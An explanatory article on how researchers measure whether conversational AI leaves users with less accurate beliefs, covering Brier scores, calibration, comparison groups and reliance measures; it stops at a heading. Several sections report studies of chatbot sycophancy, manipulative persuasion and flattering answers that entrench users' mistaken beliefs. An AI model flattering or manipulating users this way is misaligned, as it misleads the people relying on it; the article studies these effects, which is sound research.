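# Measuring how conversational AI can impair users' ability to form accurate beliefs

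## What does it mean for a chatbot to impair belief formation?

A chatbot impairs belief formation when using it leaves a person with less accurate beliefs, or less appropriate confidence in them, than a stated alternative would have, such as using a search engine, reading a reference book or asking a friend. It also impairs belief formation when it leaves the person less able to reach accurate beliefs later. True answers can have these effects as well as false ones.

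In a hypothetical exchange, a 60-year-old man asks a chatbot whether vitamin E could help protect him from prostate cancer. The chatbot replies that vitamin E is an antioxidant, that cancer researchers have long been interested in antioxidants, and that in a trial of smokers, the men who took vitamin E developed fewer prostate cancers. All three statements are true, but after the conversation, his estimate of the chance that a daily capsule would lower his risk has risen from 40% to 73%.

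The reply omitted a later trial that tested his question directly, with over 35,000 men. According to the US National Cancer Institute's (NCI) question-and-answer page, *Selenium and Vitamin E Cancer Prevention Trial (SELECT)*, over an average of seven years doctors diagnosed 76 prostate cancers per 1,000 men taking only vitamin E, compared with 65 per 1,000 men on placebos. *Vitamin E and the risk of prostate cancer* concluded that the supplement significantly raised the risk among healthy men. NCI thinks the result in smokers may have been due to chance, and it advises men not to take vitamin E to prevent cancer.

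### Output, belief and capacity

In this case the chatbot's output was true, but the user's belief got worse. The reverse also happens. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and the user knows the right one, the false output does no damage. A person's capacity to form beliefs is also distinct from the accuracy of the beliefs they already hold. A student who gets a correct solution to every exercise from a chatbot may finish the term with only true beliefs about those exercises and still be unable to spot a wrong solution.

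Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call the weakening of a user's own reasoning "cognitive deskilling". They worry especially about AI agents that solve problems before users have put them into words, because this could erode curiosity and reflective judgement. They also see possible gains, for instance from systems that point out fallacies or users' blind spots. Their argument is about where the technology may lead, and they do not measure the harms or the gains.

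Some lost skills hardly matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They hold that losing a skill disempowers someone only if that skill is integral to seeing the world accurately or to judging and acting by one's own values. That seems right, but it makes the harm hard to assess in advance, because much depends on whether the tool stays available and whether its user could tell if it went wrong.

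### Terms for belief and influence

Confidence, or credence, is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1 or a percentage. Yes-or-no questions miss much of it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that users could keep the same stance after hearing from an AI but hold it more or less strongly. If the man in the example had started at 55%, he would have answered "yes" both times, and a yes-or-no survey would have recorded no effect.

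Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 70% confidence are true. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about factual claims, points out that calibration is a separate skill from accuracy. Someone who gets 90 out of 100 answers right but feels only 60% sure of each is more accurate, but worse calibrated, than someone who gets 60 right with the same confidence. Suspending judgement means declining to answer because one does not know enough.

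Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods, because a sycophantic chatbot can entrench a mistaken belief with true examples if it picks the ones that fit. Reliance means following an AI's advice, right or wrong, and is often sensible. Dependence means that a person judges worse, or feels unable to judge, without the AI.

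### Truth as the standard

Calling a belief "worse" requires a standard, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman's veritism suits this subject well. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) counts a social practice as intellectually good if, on average, it increases the "truth-possession" of the people who use it, and as bad if it decreases it. Moving from .40 to .80 confidence in a claim is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. A later essay with the same main title, *Social Epistemology* (2009), ranks true belief above suspended judgement, and suspended judgement above false belief.

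By this standard, a chatbot also does harm if it hedges so heavily that a user's confidence in a well-established fact drops from 90% to 60%. Because Goldman judges practices by their average effect, one bad conversation about vitamin E is not enough to show that a chatbot does harm overall. It illustrates how harm can happen but doesn't show how often it happens.

Goldman and the mathematician Moshe Shaked also proved a result that helps to explain what went wrong. It concerns people who revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, which weighs how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true against how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Such people can expect to gain in truth-possession provided that their estimates of those two probabilities match the real ones. (They must also start out neither certain of the hypothesis nor certain of its falsehood, and the evidence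 must be likelier on one side than the other.)

Suppose the man assumes that a chatbot would give an encouraging reply with probability 0.8 if vitamin E works and 0.2 if it does not. Starting from 0.4, his new confidence is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

But suppose this chatbot gives an encouraging reply 80% of the time whether or not the supplement works. Then its reply isn't evidence either way, and he should have stayed at 40%. He did the arithmetic correctly but misjudged how reliable the chatbot was. Batista and Griffiths attribute the effect of sycophancy to this kind of error, in which users treat examples that a chatbot chose to fit their hypothesis as independent evidence.

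*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language replaces checking, and locates the core harm in the skipped evaluation rather than in any falsehood. A veritist can agree that people who stop checking run a risk, but would want to see a loss of accuracy, now or later, before calling it harm. If skipping the check is itself the harm, researchers only need to observe whether users check, but if it is only a risk factor, they have to test what users believe.

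### Five routes to harm

Research on the subject follows five main routes from a conversation to a worse belief or a weaker believer:

- An answer can make users surer than its accuracy warrants, a problem that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, study as a gap between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own.
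- A true answer can lack the caveat that would have changed the user's mind, as with vitamin E.
- A chatbot can agree with a mistaken view that the user has already expressed.
- It can argue one side of a question persuasively enough to draw the user away from the truth.
- Users who regularly hand over their judgements can become dependent and lose practice at judging alone.

Real conversations mix these routes. If the man had mentioned that he was already keen on supplements, his case would have involved agreement as well as a missing caveat. Most of the routes can also help the user, as when a chatbot argues persuasively for a true conclusion or agrees with someone who is right.

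### Why factual benchmarks miss them

A process measure records what the AI does, such as how often it uses manipulative tactics, while an outcome measure records what happens to the person, such as a change in the accuracy of their beliefs. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they counted the model's manipulative cues and tracked what participants believed and did afterwards. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed, so counting cues cannot replace measuring the effects on people. However, their outcome measure does not distinguish changes of belief towards the truth from changes away from it.

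Benchmarks of factual accuracy measure only the process. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about images, recall of facts from memory, questions that need a web search, and faithfulness to a supplied document. Automated judges score every response. For the image questions, human annotators list the facts that a satisfactory answer must contain, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Requiring the essential facts catches some omissions. The chatbot's reply about vitamin E would have failed if a similar list had included SELECT.

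Factuality benchmarks score a model's answers without observing how they affect a reader. The score is the same whether an answer leaves its reader 60% sure or 99% sure. A factoid question with no opinion attached can't show whether the model tends to agree with users, and no single answer can show what months of use do to a person's judgement. Marchal and colleagues complain that these benchmarks are mostly narrow question-and-answer sets from static sources, and they want tests of how well an AI keeps its knowledge accurate as new information comes in. Those would be better tests of the AI, but they still wouldn't measure its effect on the reader.

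In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the gap arose because some users described their symptoms incompletely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but users often left it out of their own answers. The models' scores on matched medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with users' results. All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may be smaller with newer ones, but exam scores alone could not show that.

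Some newer benchmarks simulate users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents 48,540 simulated conversations and uses a model judge (a language model that grades in place of a human rater) to check them for behaviour likely to help or harm people. Its developers say the scores are behavioural proxies and do not directly measure effects on users. User approval is not a reliable substitute for measuring those effects either. In *It Matters How You Say It*, AI advice generally improved participants' accuracy, but the style of advice they liked best produced no gain that remained significant after statistical correction.

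### Compared with what?

People also form poor beliefs without AI, from friends, newspapers and search engines. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and got similarly slanted results. The man with the vitamin E question might have searched in the same way. If he would otherwise have found the National Cancer Institute's page, the chatbot harmed his belief. If he would otherwise have asked a friend who swears by supplements, and come away 90% sure, the chatbot helped him somewhat. The same conversation and resulting belief can therefore count as harm or benefit, depending on where he would otherwise have looked for an answer.

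A claim of harm needs a comparison condition, such as no help, a search engine, a static text, or another chatbot. Goldman similarly asks which available practice would best lead people to the truth. Measuring beliefs before and after a conversation cannot answer that question alone. If a user's confidence in a true claim rises from 40% to 60%, but ten minutes of searching would have raised it to 90%, the user is still worse off than if they had searched.

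The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot group, so this result compares chatbots with people's usual methods. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what conversation adds to slanted text, but not how either compares with a balanced account.

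### Worse beliefs and worse consequences

A belief can become less accurate without any practical harm to the person who holds it. The man may never buy the capsules. But if he takes the trial's dose of 400 international units a day for five and a half years, NCI's figures imply about 11 extra prostate cancers for every 1,000 men like him over seven years. The size of an error is a poor guide to how serious its consequences will be. Someone who becomes just as wrong about a medieval battle has had their beliefs impaired just as much but will probably never suffer for it, while a slight change in how seriously a person takes chest pain could be fatal.

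Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so they use small stakes. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to make a commitment in principle and then one involving money. Bean and colleagues scored what participants thought was wrong with a patient separately from what they decided to do about it, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants who used chatbots did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, but did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

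## How can a user's beliefs be scored before and after a conversation?

In the basic experiment, participants state how likely they think each of a set of claims is to be true, and the researchers already know which ones are. The researchers then randomly assign participants to talk to a chatbot or do something else, such as search the web, and ask for the same judgements immediately afterwards. Ideally they ask again some weeks later, without a chatbot available, because a change that fades within a fortnight matters less than one that lasts. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes either from what they did in between or from chance.

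Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute used much of this design in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated all the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much answers change when people simply answer the same question twice.

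Participants gave their ratings on a seven-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Such a scale can show whether a belief moved in the right direction but not whether it is well calibrated, because a six out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Measuring calibration requires asking for probabilities, which many people find awkward. Asking for frequencies instead can help. For example, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) asked participants to imagine playing a game 100 times and judge how often a predictor would be right.

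### The Brier score

The most common way to score a set of probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between each forecast and what happened, then averaging. If *p* is a person's confidence in a claim, and *y* is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, then over *N* claims

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

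A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores on that scale need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

The squaring gives people a reason to report what they really think. Suppose someone privately believes that a claim has probability *q* of being true, but reports *p*. By their own lights, the score they should expect is

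*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Simpler rules can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were just the distance between *p* and *y*, a person who was 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that a linear score of this general kind is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Brier wrote that, under the squared rule, forecasters gain nothing by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

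### Ten questions and an overconfident user

Suppose a user faces ten questions with two options each and has no idea about any of them. With 50% confidence on every question, the user's Brier score is 0.25, and guessing would get five right on average. The user then consults a chatbot that is right on seven of the ten, and adopts each of its answers at 95% confidence. The score is now 0.0025 on each of the seven and 0.9025 on each of the three:

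(7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725.

The user now gets seven answers right instead of an expected five, but has a worse Brier score than before. If the user had adopted the same answers with 70% confidence, the score would have improved to 0.21.

More generally, a user who adopts every answer from a source with accuracy *a*, and holds each with confidence *c*, scores (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Here *a* is 0.7, so any confidence between 50% and 90% would have improved the user's score, and any confidence above 90% would have worsened it.

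Whether the user is worse off depends on what they do with the answers. They are better off in a quiz that counts correct answers, or if they bet on all ten answers at even stakes, winning seven bets and losing three. But suppose each bet wins £1 if the answer is right and loses £4 if it is wrong, so a bet makes money on average only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The overconfident user takes all ten bets and loses £5, while a user who is 50% or 70% confident declines them and loses nothing. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score in effect gives equal weight to every such threshold for action. That makes it a fair summary when researchers don't know how people will use their beliefs, though knowing the use would be better.

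### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score can't tell a researcher whether a user lacks information or has misjudged how good their information is. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts that help to separate these faults, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that *n* answers share the confidence *P*, and let *f* be the fraction of those claims that are true. Let *m* be the fraction true across the whole set. Then

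Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (*n*/*N*) × (*P* − *f*)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*/*N*) × (*f* − *m*)²
- uncertainty = *m*(1 − *m*).

Despite its name, reliability is best at zero, where stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that many researchers now call this term calibration loss. Resolution is higher when the share of true claims differs more between a person's levels of confidence. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of true and false claims in the set.

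The arithmetic is simplest if we double the example to twenty questions, with the first option correct on ten. The chatbot picks each option ten times and is right on seven of each. The user is therefore 95% confident in the first option on ten questions, where that option is correct seven times, and 5% confident in it on the other ten, where it is correct three times.

| | Before: 50% on everything | After: adopts answers at 95% | After: adopts answers at 70% |
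|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 50% (expected) | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence in the correct option | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

The chatbot conveyed information that improved resolution by 0.04, but the user's excess confidence worsened reliability by 0.0625, which more than cancelled the gain. A researcher who saw only the total score might conclude that the chatbot's answers were useless, when the remedy is for users to trust them less.

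The resolution and reliability terms need to be read together. Resolution doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time achieves the maximum resolution. The errors show up in that forecaster's very poor reliability term.

The uncertainty term also explains why researchers should compare people only on the same questions. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where a lower score is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so giving every patient a 10% chance would have scored 0.09. The rate among the second doctor's patients was 45%, and giving each of them a 45% chance would have scored 0.2475. Only the second doctor did better than these constant forecasts, despite having the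 worse score. A study that lets people put their own questions to a chatbot has this problem, because its groups may end up with questions of different difficulty.

### Calibration error and the area under the curve

Many studies of AI report two other measures, one for calibration and one for discrimination. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each:

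Expected calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

In the ten-question example all the answers fall into one bin, and the error is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

Calibration error is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a user is overconfident or underconfident, and 0.25 could mean either. Researchers should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. A user can also have no calibration error without knowing any of the answers. For example, the user who said 50% to everything had none. Yates complained in 1982 that research emphasized calibration at the expense of more important skills, and the complaint still applies to studies that report only calibration error.

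Measuring a person's calibration error also takes many answers. If each bin holds only one answer, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and even a well-calibrated person will look badly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues had too few answers per person to avoid this, so they pooled everyone's. But pooling can hide errors. If two users give the same number of answers, all at 80% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other always, the pooled error is zero although neither is well calibrated.

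The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the person was more confident in the correct one, with ties usually counting as half. Random confidence gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike resolution, the AUC reflects direction, so someone who is always more confident in their wrong answers gets 0.

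The user who adopted every answer at 95% has an AUC of 0.5, because they were as confident in their three wrong answers as in their right ones. AUC ignores the overall level of confidence. Someone who gives 51% to all their correct answers and 50% to all their wrong ones has a perfect AUC, as does someone who gives 99% and 98%. AUC is undefined for a participant who gets everything right, because there are no wrong answers to pair with the right ones.

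All these measures assume that people understand which probability they are giving. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five AI models on 300 questions from a prediction market. The models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.395. Part of that second range is probably an artefact of models reporting the wrong probability. The prompt asked how confident the model was that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2-XHigh, which had the largest error, gave a figure below 50% only once. Read literally, its figures predicted "yes" almost every time, and since only 40% of the outcomes were "yes", it should have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". A person filling in a survey can easily make the same mistake, and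 the researcher will then score a sound belief as a very inaccurate one.

### Change towards the truth

Studies of AI influence often report how far people's beliefs moved, either overall or towards the AI's position. By Goldman's standard, neither figure is enough to show harm. The user in the example moved 45 points towards the chatbot on every question. That movement would have produced an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025 if the chatbot had been right on all ten questions, and a score of 0.6325 if it had been right on only three.

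*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how far participants' confidence shifted towards an AI persuader's position, which doesn't by itself show whether their beliefs became more accurate. In one comparison, the persuader was right on 63% of the first trials and 49% of the final ones. A shift towards its position would usually have been an improvement at the start, but only about half the time at the end. The paper's statistical models therefore had to control for whether the persuader was right.

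The simplest remedy is to count movement towards the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, gave correct beliefs a positive confidence score and wrong beliefs a negative one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) calculated a similar shift for people judging COVID-19 claims. Among participants with mainstream views, confidence moved 15.3 points towards the truth when two AIs debated a claim, and 12.6 points away from it when one AI argued a single side.

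Signing the change distinguishes movement toward the correct answer from movement away from it, but, like the linear penalty, it rewards overconfidence. In the table, the user who adopts everything at 95% confidence averages 68% confidence in the correct option, while the user who sensibly stops at 70% averages 58%, so a signed shift would rank the overconfident user higher. Rahman and colleagues also reported Brier scores, which were 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single AI. The single-AI score is worse than a user would get by answering 50% to every claim, but it is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers assigned that AI to argue the correct side only half the time.

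Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so it helps to count how often people switch answers. In the same study, mainstream participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single AI, compared with 8.6% of debates.

### What each comparison can show

A control group that gets no help shows how much people's beliefs would have changed anyway. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50% likely. People selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between. To account for this, the study had one group chat with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their confidence in the theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among people whose AI argued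 against it, so this drift explains little of the effect. An unrelated chat is a better control than an empty wait because it also matches the time spent and the experience of talking to a machine. Still, doing better than no help is a weak test, since almost any accurate source would pass it.

Comparing a chatbot with a search engine is a harder test, and closer to the choice most people face. Luettgau and colleagues found that researching a topic raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones by nearly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

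The claim of equal effectiveness is slightly stronger than the data support. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a range of plausible values from −0.09 to 0.13, and took this range as support for equality because it covers the whole negligible zone. The usual test of equivalence requires the reverse, that the plausible range fit inside the negligible zone. The whole benefit of researching a topic was 0.26 on the same scale, so the study has not ruled out a chatbot advantage half that size or a search advantage about a third that size. The search baseline is also changing, since search engines now often put an AI summary above the links.

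Comparing a chatbot with static text separates the effect of conversation from the effect of information. Costello and colleagues gave some participants a single message that the AI had written in reply to their particular theory, and they could not respond to it. The message achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of the full dialogue, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the AI wrote rather than from the back-and-forth. But since the message was tailored to each reader, this comparison can't show how a chatbot would compare with an encyclopaedia article. An ideal experiment would include comparison groups with no help, with search and with static text.

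### Asking, paying and counting

Asking people for their confidence may change how they behave. Someone who has just written down "80%" may think harder about the claim, or feel committed to the number. Costello and colleagues had some participants rate their theory before they set out their evidence for it, instead of after. Confidence then fell by 10.3 points during the conversation, compared with 10.9 under the usual order. The order of the questions seems to have made little difference, but everyone still gave a rating before talking to the AI. To test the effect of the rating itself, researchers could skip the first rating for a random part of each group and compare only the final answers.

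An answer of 50% is also ambiguous, because it may mean "the chances are even" or "I have no idea". Yates found that people tended to answer 50% when they felt they knew little about an event, even though how much they felt they knew was only weakly related to how good their forecasts were. A separate "I don't know" option would distinguish the two meanings.

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their score. A participant on a flat fee loses no money by reporting 95% confidence out of politeness to the chatbot. Paying by Brier score fixes that, but it may also make people check answers more carefully than they would at home, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. A prize for the best score encourages exaggeration, since extreme answers may give a participant the best chance of coming first. Researchers should also avoid paying for percentage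 improvement over a baseline. Gneiting and Raftery note that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

The choice of questions can determine whether users appear overconfident. A user who believes every answer with 95% confidence is overconfident if the chatbot is right 70% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if it is right 95% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which their models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice ones right. This is a good way to test whether people notice unreliable answers, but it can't show how often ordinary use leaves them overconfident. Measuring that requires questions similar to those people really ask and a chatbot they currently use.

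Dropout can also bias the comparison if more people leave one condition than another. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people in the dialogue group left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind, and the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat.

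Small effects need large samples. Suppose a chatbot worsens the average Brier score by 0.02, slightly less than the loss in the ten-question example, and that people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 880 people.

Adjusting for each person's score before the conversation reduces the number of people needed. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about 450 people per group are enough. Asking each person more questions makes individual scores less noisy, but it doesn't replace recruiting more people, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. For example, the 896 sessions that Rahman and colleagues analysed came from only 68 participants.

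Few experiments are large enough to detect an effect this small. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power calculation. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, most groups had about 130 people, and a comparison with the standard dialogue could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the size of the effect they were studying. When a study of that size finds no difference between a chatbot and its alternative, it rules out a large harm but could easily miss a loss like the one in the ten-question example.

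## When is relying on an AI sensible, and when is it over-reliance?

Relying on an AI is sensible when a person has good reason to expect its answer to be better than the one they would reach alone. It is over-reliance when their evidence gives them reason not to follow the AI. Sensible reliance will therefore sometimes produce a false belief, because good advisers make mistakes, and over-reliance will sometimes produce a true one. Philosophers asked when to rely on human experts decades before chatbots existed.

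### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one belief on the list, but not for all of them.

Suppose a doctor has good evidence for a diagnosis and the patient has none. Hardwig argues that the patient still has good reason to believe the diagnosis, provided the patient has good reason to think the doctor made the inquiries needed to get such evidence. This holds even if the patient could not make those inquiries, judge how well the doctor made them or understand the results. If believing experts in this way were not rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

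Hardwig also draws a stronger conclusion, that patients should not diagnose themselves even after reading up on their symptoms. They can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether the objections are good. He allows some exceptions. People may refuse to defer if they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. They cannot defer if they cannot find out who the experts are, and when the best experts disagree they should suspend judgement if they can.

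Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors and notes that many authors on such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number.

Hardwig admits that deference undermines intellectual autonomy. Deference can also leave people without understanding. Someone who learns from a physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle may have no idea what that means, and Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, likewise warns of a gap between knowledge and understanding. The philosopher Zagzebski disputes that deference undermines autonomy. She argues that people who govern their own beliefs conscientiously will sometimes believe things on authority, so deference follows from autonomy.

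The loss of understanding seems more harmful to accuracy, because a true belief held without understanding gives little help with related questions. A patient who knows that she must avoid ibuprofen, but not why, can't work out that naproxen may be a problem too.

### What a chatbot user has to go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made trust in experts look too blind. He considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject directly. He examined five sources of evidence the novice may still have about the experts themselves: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Chatbot users have some version of all five, though most are weaker than the same evidence about human experts.

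A novice can't assess the technical claims in an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He is much warier of quick, smooth delivery, which practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. A chatbot answers almost any question smoothly, so its smoothness is little evidence of expertise. Setting one AI to argue against another gives the user more to judge by, such as whether each answers the other's objections. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, this kind of debate moved participants with mainstream views towards the truth.

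Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can add support even when they are not independent. Followers who would have rejected an absurd claim add some support when they agree with the guru. Two chatbots trained on much the same text probably fall between blind followers and independent sources. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who examined the patient separately, but it is some evidence if either chatbot would sometimes have avoided the other's mistake.

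Benchmark scores are the closest thing a chatbot has to credentials. But they measure average performance on questions the user didn't ask, and Bean and colleagues' medical study found that chatbots' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. As for bias, users can easily find out which company sells a chatbot, but they will struggle to tell whether an answer was flattering because flattery brings customers back.

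That leaves the chatbot's track record, which I suspect most users rely on and which is probably their best guide. People can try a chatbot on questions they already know the answers to, or check its answers later. But a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw says people who get good results when a chatbot writes their code may slip into trusting it about mental health, where its accuracy could be very different.

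Hardwig adds the condition that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. If a chatbot links to the National Cancer Institute's page on vitamin E, the user can follow the chain to people who ran a trial. Without a source, the user can't tell whether the answer came from such people. Users therefore have the best grounds for deferring to a chatbot on familiar kinds of question, or when they can open the sources. They have the weakest grounds on a one-off question about an unfamiliar subject, which is often when they most want help.

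### Own answer, advice, final answer

Researchers usually measure reliance with the judge-advisor system, a design borrowed from research on human advice. The participant, as judge, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found that 20 used this kind of sequence, while four showed the advice from the start (some did both). They warn against using trust questionnaires in place of measuring reliance, since people may distrust a system and follow it anyway.

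When answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who puts a risk at 40%, hears 80% from a chatbot and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it fully. It is undefined if the advice matches their first answer.

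No single weight is right for everyone. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate blend gives the AI a weight of

*h*² / (*h*² + *a*²),

where *h* and *a* are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's errors and the AI's. With equal errors the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large, it is 0.8, so a person who splits the difference is relying on the AI too little.

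For questions with a right answer, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme with four cases:

| | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong at first, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person keeps their original answer. Ideally, both would be 1. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or kept their own view.

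Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 60. The user switches to 42 of the chatbot's 60 right answers and 28 of its 40 wrong ones. Relative AI reliance, the share of right answers the user switched to, is 42/60, or 0.7. Relative self-reliance, the share of wrong answers the user rejected, is 12/40, or 0.3. The user followed right and wrong advice at the same rate, so they have shown no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

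### Why a reliance rate says little

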